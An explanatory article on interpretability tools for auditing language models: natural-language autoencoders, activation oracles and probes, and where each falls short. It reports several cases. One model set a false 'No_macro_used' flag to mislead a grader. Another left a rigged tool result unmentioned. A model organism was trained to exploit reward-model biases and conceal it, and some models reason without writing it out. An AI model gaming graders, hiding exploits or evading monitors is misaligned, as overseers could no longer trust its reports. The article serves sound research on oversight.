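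The reconstructor provides another way to check the description's claims. If a claim reflects what is in the activations, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

These tests cover only claims about the text the model had read, which anyone can check against that text. They don't measure how often an NLA is wrong about what a model suspects or intends, and auditors care most about those claims.

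Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write example texts that should produce activations similar to the ones in question. These texts are easier to check than a description because the auditor can run each one through the original model and measure the similarity. For one Qwen model, they matched new activations better than an NLA did. The auditor still has to work out what the examples have in common and whether it matters for the model's behavior.

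### From a description to a cause

Auditors have used NLA descriptions mainly to form hypotheses to test in other ways. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the user's message mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" made no difference. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

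In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and they referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of how features influenced the answer supported the conclusion that the model had noticed the discrepancy. An auditor who searched the descriptions only for "deception" could easily have reached a more alarming conclusion.

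### Gaming the score

A model trained to get high scores may learn to get them without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a training transcript in which the model had to write a script without macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called `No_macro_used` to `True`. According to the NLA descriptions, the model was reasoning about how a grader would see the script and treated the variable as a way to mislead the grader, but none of this reasoning appeared in its text.

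A careful reader could still have found the macro and the false variable in the script. The NLA's output also indicated a likely motive, which helps distinguish an attempt to fool the grader from a careless mistake. This single example doesn't show how often internal monitoring would catch reward hacking that a review of the text misses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the connection between a description and behavior more directly in a toy setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. They then edited a description to say that even numbers led to a penalty, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token of the prompt. The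 model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random change of the same kind.

This is better evidence than the description alone because it shows that the information about the reward affected the answer. However, the behavior depends on small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

### Finding the reason behind several odd behaviors

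NLAs also helped in a more complete audit. Researchers first trained the audited model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score responses during training. The biases ranged from rewarding recipes with chocolate to penalizing advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

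To succeed, an AI agent had to discover this common cause, not just individual biases. Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for single biases but not the idea that connected them.

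The result is a limited guide to auditing an unfamiliar model. The NLA read a layer where earlier research had already located a feature for reward-model bias. When the researchers trained NLAs on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned specific biases but never their common cause. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When the agent could search the training dataset that contained the invented study, it found the study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no further benefit. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found.

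### Asking an oracle

An auditor with a specific suspicion can ask an activation oracle about it. The oracle is usually a copy of the audited model with extra training. It receives activations in place of ordinary text and a question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", then writes an answer.

Training an oracle takes fairly little compute. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million examples and 90 hours of processor time for a model with 70 billion parameters. The main stage of NLA training took 576 hours, on slightly older processors, for a model less than half that size. More recent oracles read more of the model. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer and can cover up to 2,048 tokens. The *Research* page of Transluce, the nonprofit where Steinhardt works, lists an August 2026 report on extending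 oracles to models with a trillion parameters.

The weakness is that an oracle, being a capable language model, can guess a plausible answer from the question itself. It may also recover the words near the activation and answer from those, which researchers call text inversion. If a user has just written "this is only a test" and an oracle answers that the model thinks it's being tested, the answer may add nothing to what a reader of the conversation would already know.

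*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that text inversion explained many apparent successes of a publicly released set of oracles. The oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and became confidently false when the researchers pressed for details. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that oracles answer in plain text, with no indication of how certain they are. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question changed an oracle's scores by about 10% in either direction.

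An auditor can reduce some of these problems by giving the oracle only two answers to choose from. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks the oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then repeats the question with the two words swapped. It measures how strongly the oracle favors one word over the other each time and averages the results, which corrects for a preference for whichever word comes last. The auditor gets a score instead of a sentence, but the method works only if the auditor already knows which two answers to offer.

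Hollinsworth and colleagues used an oracle only to examine the denials of hidden goals. They used probes elsewhere because oracles take far more compute to run. They were also concerned that an oracle that shares most of its machinery with the model it monitors might collude with that model, which a small probe can't do.

### When models write down less of their reasoning

Most monitoring still relies on what models write, including their reasoning. Anthropic has made internal monitoring a priority partly because monitoring this text may become less reliable (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). According to the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor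 than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings make internal tools more important, but they aren't evidence that the tools can find what the text leaves out.

The compute an NLA needs also limits how much of a model's activity it can cover. It writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full, and agents often produce much longer ones, so auditors have to choose which passages to examine. A probe can search whole transcripts with little compute and flag suspicious passages, but it will tend to flag those that resemble its training examples. To find unfamiliar faults, auditors can also examine a random sample of passages, or start from behavior that already looks odd, as Anthropic did with the replies in Russian.
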